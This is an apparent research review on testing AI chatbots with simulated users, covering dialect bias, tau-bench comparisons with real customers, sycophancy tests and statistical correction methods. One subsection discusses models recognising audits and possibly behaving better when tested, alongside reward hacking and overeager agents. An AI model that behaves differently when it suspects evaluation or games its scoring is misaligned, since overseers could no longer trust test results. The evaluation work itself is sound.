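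One explanation is that the models seldom connected the subtler signals with a group. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99% of the time from a stated identity, but at most 15% of the time from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. A third model, OLMo 2, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. OLMo 2 must have been reacting to the language itself, so training a model to ignore race might do nothing about its response to dialect.

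Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six signals across seven models. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute:

- 20 of the 24 when the user stated an identity
- 9 when the prompt included a real person's earlier conversation
- 1 when the system prompt gave the user's name

These counts don't measure the size of the differences. The result for conversations is also less certain, because each group had only five conversations and the researchers did not control their topics. Conversations written by a language model were among the signals that changed answers most compared with giving no signal, so they may be poor substitutes for real conversations.

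Topic seems to explain much of the effect of earlier conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added advice questions to more than 34,000 conversations by people who had reported their own demographics. Significant gaps between the most different groups were at most $571 in recommended salary and 4.9 percentage points on yes-or-no questions. Differences between individual conversations reached $20,000 and 50 points, though this comparison exaggerates the contrast because averages vary less than individual cases. But topic also predicted the advice better than demographics did in a regression. A paired test holds the topic of the request fixed.

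Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that people really use and reporting the result for each, along with the range. A developer should pay most attention to the signals that are common in its own traffic. A large gap produced by a stated identity reveals a weakness in the system, but it has little effect on the group's overall results if almost no one states their identity.

### Checking a synthetic prompt set

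Evaluators may have few real prompts before a launch, so they often have a language model write synthetic ones. They can compare these with any real prompts they have, separately for each group.

An evaluator can check whether synthetic prompts are distinguishable from real ones by training a classifier on some of each and testing it on the rest. If the two sets are equally large, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Simulated users usually fail such tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier distinguished the behaviour of 20 simulators from that of real users with 95% to 99.6% accuracy. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the last message of 998 real chats. A language model then scored how user-like the messages were, giving the real ones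 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. They differed most in how they paced information.

Two sets of real prompts can also differ. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained user models on different collections of real chats and gave them the same goals. A classifier trained only on real chats could still tell, with 59% to 75% accuracy, which of two collections a user model came from. The evaluator should compare synthetic prompts with real ones from the same product if possible, and use how well the classifier separates two real collections as a baseline. If the classifier is detecting something trivial, such as capital letters, the evaluator can correct that and see whether the system's failure rate changes.

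**Do topics, length and errors match?** *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic and real questions for a system that answers from a collection of documents. The synthetic questions were long, spread across the whole collection and always answerable. The real ones were short and concentrated on a few pages, and nearly half needed live information or a refusal. Returning the five most requested pages for every question scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

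The errors in synthetic messages have to match those of real users within each group. If the synthetic messages from non-native speakers contain too few spelling mistakes, for example, the test could miss a real gap between groups.

**Do speakers accept the dialect?** It's safer to translate real dialect messages into standard English, as was done with the tweets Hofmann and colleagues used, than to translate in the other direction, because language models have seen far more standard English. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate prompts into African American English and had one native speaker review them. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), two native speakers checked model-written Nigerian English and Pidgin for meaning and authenticity. The paper acknowledges that the features still reflect what a model has learned about these varieties. Haq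 and Saldías relied on published descriptions of the dialects instead of native speakers.

A sentence can be grammatical in a dialect even if nobody would type it to a chatbot. Several speakers of the dialect, of different ages, could read a mix of synthetic and real messages, without knowing which are which, and judge whether someone would type each one to a chatbot. If they reject 30% of the synthetic messages and 5% of the real ones, the rendering is probably poor. The evaluator can also compare how often typical features of the dialect occur in synthetic and real messages, as with the caricature measures for personas. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by recruiting speakers of African American English to use an agent.

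Rewriting a prompt in another dialect can change its meaning. Haq and Saldías's control prompt asks only for a short one-sentence response, but their African American English version also says that the user needs help and wants a quick answer. These additions could account for part of any difference in the responses. Evaluators can catch such changes by asking readers, each shown only one version of a pair, to write down what the user wants, how urgent it is and what a good answer must include. If the descriptions differ between versions, the pair needs rewriting.

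Added text can affect the response even if it says nothing about identity. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by replacing each identity cue in a five-turn dialogue with a neutral remark, so both versions have the same number of turns. The two versions also need separate conversations. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in pairs and found that their judgments of dialects can change when the dialects are presented together.

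## Simulated users compared with real people in conversation

In a conversation, each user message depends on the system's last reply and affects its next one, so a simulated user has many more chances to go wrong than a single prompt does. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from customer service, where researchers have replaced the simulated user with real people and changed nothing else.

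### τ-bench and its simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents that handle returns, exchanges and flight changes, using 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer by following a short instruction that the agent can't see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database.

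Yao and colleagues refined each instruction until only one final database state was correct. After the conversation, a program compares the database with that state and checks that the agent mentioned any required facts, such as the size of a refund. The customer's exact words don't affect the score, so researchers can give the same instruction to a person and keep the agent and the scoring fixed. Any difference in the agent's success beyond chance then comes from the user.

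To measure the difference, researchers group the tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

Calibration error = Σw·|human success − simulated success|

Here w is the share of tasks or conversations at each difficulty level. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With people, the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. With simulated users, it succeeds on 90% and 30%. Both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points, because errors at different levels can't cancel.

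### The four-country study

Seshadri and colleagues first ran a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a gap of up to nine points for a difference between the agents.

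They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

| Group | Ages | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
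| African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Because the American groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap.

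The study didn't test whether language models are worse at imitating some groups than others, though its calibration errors could be read that way. It used the same simulated customers for every group and had removed names and personality cues from their instructions. The researchers chose the 18 tasks so that three fell at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% for every group. The success rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English was 10.6 points below that average. If the six levels have equal weight, the calibration error for these speakers can't be smaller than 10.6, so about half of their 20.3 reflects only their lower success rate.

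The study therefore shows that one generic simulator fits some groups better than others, but not how well a simulator would do with a persona for each group. Seshadri and colleagues did give the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from each of the three other countries. This lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. They didn't try a persona for African American Vernacular English.

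### Regression to the mean

The six difficulty levels are also imprecise because they came from only five simulated runs of each task. If the agent's true success rate with the simulated customer is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which puts the task in the 0% level. If the agent then succeeds with 20% of real people, the comparison shows an error of 20 points even though the simulator is perfect.

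The size of this effect depends on how the true success rates are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the results would be:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average true success rate | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of about 9 points, or perhaps 5 if most tasks were either very easy or nearly impossible. Chance could therefore explain much of the 11.7-point error for speakers of Standard American English.

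Regression to the mean can't fully explain the differences between the results with simulated customers and those with real people. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants, about twice what regression to the mean would predict. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants.

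Chance also makes the study's tests of different prompts hard to interpret. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to another difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if true success rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the prompt unchanged would also move about 11 tasks.

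Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. People caused more of the failures themselves, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instruction. The experiment may have caused some of these mistakes, since participants had to learn what they wanted from a task sheet and real customers don't.

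### The comparison of 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with all 165 tasks. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They divided the conversations into three batches, each covering every task once, so they could compare people with other people. They also had 31 language models play the same customers.

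Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- how much information the user gives, and how early
- how the user asks for and gives clarification
- reactions to errors, such as frustration or a change of approach
- agreement with people's ratings of the agent
- 100 × (1 − calibration error)

The first four scores compare how often people and simulators do certain things. If a behaviour's rate is H for people and M for a simulator, the score is 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 48.

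| Customer | Style | Agreement with ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another batch of people | 87.4 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, while GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error in the main results. GPT-4o's error was close to that of the human batches, although its style was very different from theirs. A simulator can therefore get the success rate roughly right without writing like a person. But each human batch had only one conversation per task, so chance alone would produce an error of about 0.08 between two groups of people. The study couldn't have detected a small difference between GPT-4o and real customers.

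Outcomes have little influence on the index. Raising the calibration error from 0.096 to 0.220, the worst in the main results, lowers the index by only about 2 points, while GPT-4o's unrealistic style lowers its score by about 9. An evaluator who wants to estimate a success rate should look at the calibration error directly. The study's version of this error is also less affected by regression to the mean, because each task's difficulty is the average over all the simulators.

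Most of the simulators were too cooperative. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three. When the agent found the wrong flight reservation, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that reservation. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulators.

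Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously after the conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic scoring often disagreed with the participants. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Fixed scoring makes the comparison between users fair, but matching the database isn't the same as helping the customer.

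The human sample may also include fewer confused or careless people than a real customer population, because the researchers kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged to be good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable.

### Sycophancy

A test of sycophancy depends more on the user's behaviour than a customer-service task does, because the user supplies the pressure to agree. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison of simulated and real users. The study brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants based on Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment playing each participant, using their demographics, values and own description of how an AI should behave.

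Overall, the simulated users ranked the four assistants in the same order as people did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also chose the assistant presented first in 44.9% of trials and the one presented last in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias averaged out, but with a fixed order it could have determined the ranking.

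The simulated users were more sycophantic than real people, scoring 3.41 compared with 1.18 on a ten-point scale for flattery, unwarranted agreement and seeking approval. The assistants' replies to the simulated users were also more sycophantic, by 0.41 points, so this simulation would overstate how sycophantic the assistants are with real users.

A test with simulated users could also miss sycophancy that builds up over time. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to precede a more sycophantic reply, and the reverse was also true. With simulated users, a more sycophantic message tended to precede a less sycophantic reply. These are small correlations from one older simulator, but they matter for tests of long conversations, where the concern is that the user and the assistant will reinforce each other's sycophancy.

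Many sycophancy tests need a user who holds on to a mistaken view when the assistant corrects it. GPT-6 Luna is poorly suited to simulating such a user. Huang found that it pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements, while real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement.

Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 48.8% of the time when it judged the assistant incorrect. Real users pushed back 19.3% and 23.8% of the time. Luna also corrected views it was supposed to express. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, simulating that user, explained why it was wrong.

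A user like this puts much more pressure on an assistant that has made a mistake, when giving way is the right response, than on a correct one, when giving way would be sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much more like people, but pushed back after 50% and 43% of challenges, about twice as often as real users. Huang's results rely on language models to identify pushback and errors. Luna was still less sensitive to disagreement than people when one other model judged the pushback, but there was almost no difference when another did.

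Planning the pressure in advance can keep a simulated user from abandoning its position. Each scenario in *FIGS*, a 500-scenario benchmark by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), includes a plan of the arguments and pressure the user can use in each turn. The simulator adapts its wording to the assistant's replies. The benchmark is better at finding failures than at estimating how common they are, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote every scenario twice and, where possible, kept a version in which a test model failed.

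### Vulnerable users

Evaluations of mental-health safety often rely on clinicians' opinions instead of comparing simulated users with real ones. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians generally found the benchmark's early simulated users highly realistic. Belli and colleagues later warned against drawing conclusions from such ratings. Clinicians may be most familiar with transcripts of talk therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

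*SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots with simulated teenagers, used four clinicians to compare two simulators. The clinicians assessed ten conversations, knowing that all the teenagers were simulated but not which simulator had produced each conversation. This procedure can identify the more convincing simulator, but both could still differ greatly from real teenagers. Including real conversations, with consent and with private details removed, would make the test much stronger.

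*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users who had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis. It states that the user profiles are not calibrated to real patients. They are meant to stress-test the chatbots, so the results can show that a failure is possible but not how often patients would encounter it.

Kirk and colleagues' study offers some direct evidence, since one of its four tasks was to talk about emotional wellbeing. Real conversations were more varied on this task than on any other, but the simulated ones were still very similar to one another. The participants weren't chosen for being vulnerable, so this is only weak evidence about people in crisis, but it suggests that a hundred simulated users in distress may cover far fewer situations than a hundred real ones.

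### Whether systems recognise simulated users

Even a realistic simulated user could give misleading results if the system under test recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. This is a particular concern for automated audits. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic developed, one language model plays the user and invents the rest of the situation, including the system prompt and tool results. Another model then scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 scores, including sycophancy and awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

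Systems sometimes say that they think they are being tested, but the simulated user may not be the reason. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) found no case in which a system spontaneously mentioned that an AI was simulating the user. The paper made audits more realistic by revising the auditor's output and by testing systems inside a real coding tool. Its summary, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, reports that this tripled the realism win rate, which measures how often a judge mistakes an audit for real use when comparing it with a real transcript. Systems also voiced suspicion much less often.

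More realistic user messages did little to make audits harder to recognise. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes models that write prompts hard to distinguish from those in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Audits that used these prompts were still recognisable because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations had an unnatural structure. An audit that repeatedly leads up to a tempting chance to misbehave may look artificial even when the user's messages are realistic.

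It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a system's behaviour. In a study published by Anthropic, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This is mild evidence that the less realistic audits had not understated reward hacking, although even the more realistic ones were fairly easy to spot. A system might also recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic released Petri 2.0, it expected greater realism to reduce this unspoken awareness but had no concrete evidence of how much.

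A system can also treat simulated users differently without recognising that they are simulated. Kirk and colleagues attribute part of the assistants' extra sycophancy to how the simulated users wrote and what they discussed. A system that behaves differently with simulated users than with real ones has therefore not necessarily detected a test.

Starting from a real conversation avoids some of these problems. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real coding sessions and has an auditor continue them. The continuations had a win rate of 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the original sessions, after the researchers cut both to the same length. The comparison set included real sessions with misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone would not mark a transcript as an audit. This method needs logs of real use, which a developer won't have before launch.

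### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make one behaviour more realistic and another less so. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

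Huang tried two remedies with Luna. Showing it real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate, but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. Pushback was then 12 percentage points more common after a challenge than after an endorsement, close to the 10-point difference for real users in the same sample. But Luna still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong, so it was partly checking facts.

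A more thorough remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained a small model, UserLM-8b, this way because models trained as assistants tend to be too cooperative when they simulate users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared UserLM-8b with six prompted simulators, using 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, from computer hardware to mental health. Each simulator received a summary of the real user's task. The distance scores below are 0 when the simulated and real distributions match.

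| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona written for the task | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

UserLM-8b was the most realistic overall. The personas written for each task made disclosure less realistic in all three models tested, probably because the simulators recited the personas' details. Simulated users who volunteer so much make a chatbot's task easier, since it rarely has to ask for missing information.

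UserLM-8b had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of many of the test conversations. It did much worse as a τ-bench customer, with an index of 62.0 and a calibration error of 0.140. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it put almost twice as many names, order numbers and similar identifiers into each message as people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complex instructions. A simulator trained on open-ended chats may therefore need more training, or a larger underlying model, before it can play a customer with a specific problem.

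Realistic individual conversations can still add up to an unrealistic population, for example with too many curious users and too few impatient ones. GroupPersona, a method from Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Individual Personas*, tries to correct the mix:

1. Label each real conversation on 12 aspects of the user's behaviour, such as intent, politeness, persistence and how the user recovers from misunderstandings.
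2. Set aside labels that others predict. If users who give commands nearly always write briefly, brevity adds little information about them.
3. Group conversations whose remaining labels are similar.
4. Write a profile for each group that includes its typical behaviour, number of turns and message length.
5. Choose profiles in proportion to the size of each group, and have a language model play them.

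Using GroupPersona resembles fitting a table of profiles to a census, except that the attributes describe what users do. To test the method, the researchers created PopAlign-Bench, four sets of conversations, each with 1,000 for training and 500 for testing. GroupPersona reduced the average divergence from the real behaviour distributions to 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best of seven other methods. It had the lowest divergence on three sets and tied on the fourth.

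The other methods had no information about how common each behaviour was, so part of this gain comes from giving GroupPersona more data. The divergence also compares one behaviour at a time, so it doesn't measure whether behaviours occur in the right combinations. The conversations in PopAlign-Bench are between people, and come from Reddit and two older dialogue datasets. A developer could apply GroupPersona to its own chat logs, but there is no evidence yet that the resulting simulated users would reproduce a chatbot's failure rate with real users.

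## Combining simulated users with a human sample

Adding more simulated users doesn't correct the way they behave. In one version of the four-group example, the simulated users have the right mix of profiles, but the older, infrequent internet users among them write too clearly. The evaluation then gives a failure rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 3.6%, and a larger simulation only narrows the interval around the wrong number:

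| Simulated users | Estimate and 95% margin | Does the interval contain 3.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% ± 3.0 points | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2.4% ± 0.9 points | No |
| 10,000 | 2.4% ± 0.3 points | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4% ± 0.03 points | No |

With 100 simulated users, the interval contains the true rate only because it is so wide. Even a million of these simulated users would give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 240 real users, because the bias here is 1.2 points, the same as the typical error of a sample that size.

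An evaluator normally doesn't know the bias. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate its effect from questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they simulate k respondents, calculate an interval from the simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. They raise k until the intervals miss that average too often, then use the largest acceptable k for new questions of the same kind. They also widen all the intervals by a fixed factor. Adjusted for that factor, k is roughly the number of human respondents the model is worth.

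On 385 Pew opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, no model's answers were as informative as those of more than about 20 people. These models are now older. The method also guarantees coverage only on average across questions, so the interval for a particular question can miss the true value. To use the method for a chatbot, a developer would need many earlier evaluations that included both real and simulated users, which few developers have.

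### Checks that need little or no human data

Before paying for a human sample, an evaluator can check whether the simulation contradicts itself. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) had models rate how harmful various claims could be to specific groups, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If the simulated men average 2 out of 6 and the simulated women average 4, the population's average can't be 5. A stricter test is whether one fixed mix of men and women, such as half and half, could explain the population's answers to every claim on a topic.

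Of the 96 combinations of six models, four topics and four prompts, only 12 gave results compatible with the average falling between men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of the claims, and only 19 had a plausible fixed mix. Noise may explain some of the failures, because it can easily push the average outside a narrow range. For example, GPT-5-mini's ratings as men and as women differed by only 0.10 points on claims about abortion.

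Neumann and colleagues also compared the gaps with what people who know the subject would expect. They expected men and women to differ on abortion and to agree on harmless claims such as "A circle is round". None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 rated the harmless claims 0.72 points more harmful when answering as women than as men.

An evaluator can apply the range check to failure rates, but passing it is only weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. The biased simulation above passes, since its four groups have failure rates of 1%, 3%, 3% and 5% and its overall rate is 2.4%. An overall rate calculated as a weighted average of the group rates always falls within their range, so the check is useful only when the evaluator simulates the whole population separately.

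Another check is whether repeated runs agree. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a test by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared three human samples with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini on 123 variables. When a model wrote all the respondents in one batch, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. The rate rose to 0.75 when the model added respondents one after another, and to 0.86 when the model first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it, compared with 0.87 for the human samples.

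Average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The better methods made the simulations much more repeatable but improved their accuracy far less. Repeated runs can therefore show that a simulator is unstable, but a stable simulator may still make the same mistake each time.

Different models can also share a mistake. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six models' simulated answers with survey results for 60 questions in 12 countries. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and agreement between models can't reveal shared errors. Disagreement between models was more useful for predicting which comparisons between countries were wrong, because 65% of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out in those comparisons.

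Even then, disagreement between models is more useful for deciding which results to check first than for deciding which to trust. When Zerhoudi removed the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, the share with errors above 10 percentage points fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%. These figures exclude comparisons for which the data couldn't settle whether the error was above that threshold.

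### Prediction-powered inference

A human sample can correct a simulation as well as test it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for combining a small set of real observations with many predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. Applied to simulated users, it has four steps:

1. Draw N profiles from the target population, run a simulated user for each, and calculate the average outcome.
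2. Recruit n real people from the same population and record whether the system fails with each of them.
3. Run the simulator with those people's profiles, and subtract each simulated outcome from the real one.
4. Add the average difference to the average from step 1.

If yᵢ is the outcome with real person i, f(xᵢ) is the simulated outcome for that person's profile, and x̃ⱼ is a profile from the large simulation, the estimate is

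θ̂ = (1/N)·Σf(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n)·Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

If the simulator understates failures by 1.2 points on average, the second term adds 1.2 points on average, which removes the bias. But the correction also adds noise, which depends on the number of real people in the sample.

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 simulated users and recruits 400 real ones. The chatbot fails with 2.4% of the simulated users. It fails with 15 of the 400 people and 10 of their simulated counterparts, including 4 pairs in which it fails with both. The failure rate is 5/400, or 1.25 points, higher for the people than for their counterparts, and adding this difference to 2.4% gives a corrected estimate of 3.65%. The margin of error is about ±2.0 points, slightly worse than the ±1.9 points from using the 400 people alone. The simulator predicted individual failures so poorly that subtracting its predictions added noise.

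The tuned form of the method avoids this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

θ̂(λ) = ȳ + λ·(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here ȳ is the average real outcome, f̄_N is the average in the large simulation, and f̄_n is the average for the simulated counterparts of the real people. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. According to Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the best weight is

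λ* = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N)·Var(f))

| Method (invented figures) | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated users alone | 2.4% | ±0.3 points, around a biased estimate |
| 400 real people alone | 3.75% | ±1.9 points |
| Both, with a weight of 1 | 3.65% | ±2.0 points |
| Both, with the best weight (0.36) | 3.7% | ±1.8 points |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. Evaluators usually estimate the weight from the same data instead, which makes little difference in large samples.

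Hullman and colleagues explain that the method has two requirements for the human sample. The participants' profiles must come from the same population as the simulated ones, or the evaluator must know how to reweight them, and the simulator must not have been trained on the participants' data. If only confident chatbot users volunteer, the method corrects the simulation towards that group. The real and simulated users must also face the same version of the system and be scored the same way. The usual margins of error assume a reasonably large sample. With a failure rate of 3.6%, 200 people would produce only about seven failures, so an evaluator should use a method designed for rare events.

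### How much the simulation adds

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between people's real outcomes and their simulated ones. With the best weight on the simulated outcomes and a very large simulation, a sample of n people has an effective sample size of n/(1 − ρ²), the number of people needed for an equally precise estimate without a simulation.

| Correlation | Effective size of a sample of 200 people |
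|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

In the Funhouse Mirrors study, digital twins given people's answers to 500 questions reached a correlation of about 0.2. At that correlation, simulating those 200 people would have helped only as much as recruiting eight more. The simulation also has to be much larger than the human sample. If the developer simulates only 200 additional users, a correlation of 0.8 raises the effective sample to 294 instead of 556.

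Chen, Guo and Li show that when both outcomes are yes or no, no unbiased method of estimating an average can improve on 1 − ρ² with the same predictions. Their formulas also show how accurate a simulator of rare failures must be. If the chatbot fails with 10% of people, a simulator that predicts half of those failures and gives a false alarm for 5% of the other people has a correlation of only 0.46, which would make 200 people worth about 254.

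Even a perfect simulator may add little if failures are mostly a matter of chance. Suppose the simulated failure rates in the four-group example are exactly right, and only a person's group affects their chance of failure. One simulated conversation per person would have a correlation of just 0.04 with the real outcomes, because failures occur at random within each group. Averaging many simulated conversations for each profile raises the correlation to 0.20, the maximum. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) recommends averaging for a similar reason and suggests that 5 to 10 runs per person often help substantially. For failures this rare, ten runs would raise the correlation only to about 0.11.

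With a correlation of 0.20, combining the simulator with a sample of 200 people gives the precision of a sample of 208. The developer could get the same gain without a simulator by weighting the human results to match the known sizes of the four groups. To do better, the simulator needs information that predicts individual failures, such as what the person wants to ask and how they write.

### Mixed-subjects designs

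A study that combines human and simulated participants in this way has a mixed-subjects design. Researchers decide how many of each to use based on their costs and the expected correlation between human and simulated responses. The gains have so far been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues found a gain of up to 14% on two large social surveys with 100 human responses.

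Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. With a gain of 13%, many would be. But a developer who pays clinicians or hard-to-reach patients to take part might still want to add simulated users, because getting the same precision from about 11% fewer human sessions could save a lot of money.

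Researchers can also reduce the number of human respondents they need by focusing on the questions where simulated answers are hardest to correct. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys with both human and simulated answers to predict this difficulty for each new question, then assigns more respondents to the harder ones. It traces the approach to survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a random sample with a model's predictions. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, concludes that simulated subjects can make a human sample more informative but cannot fully replace it.

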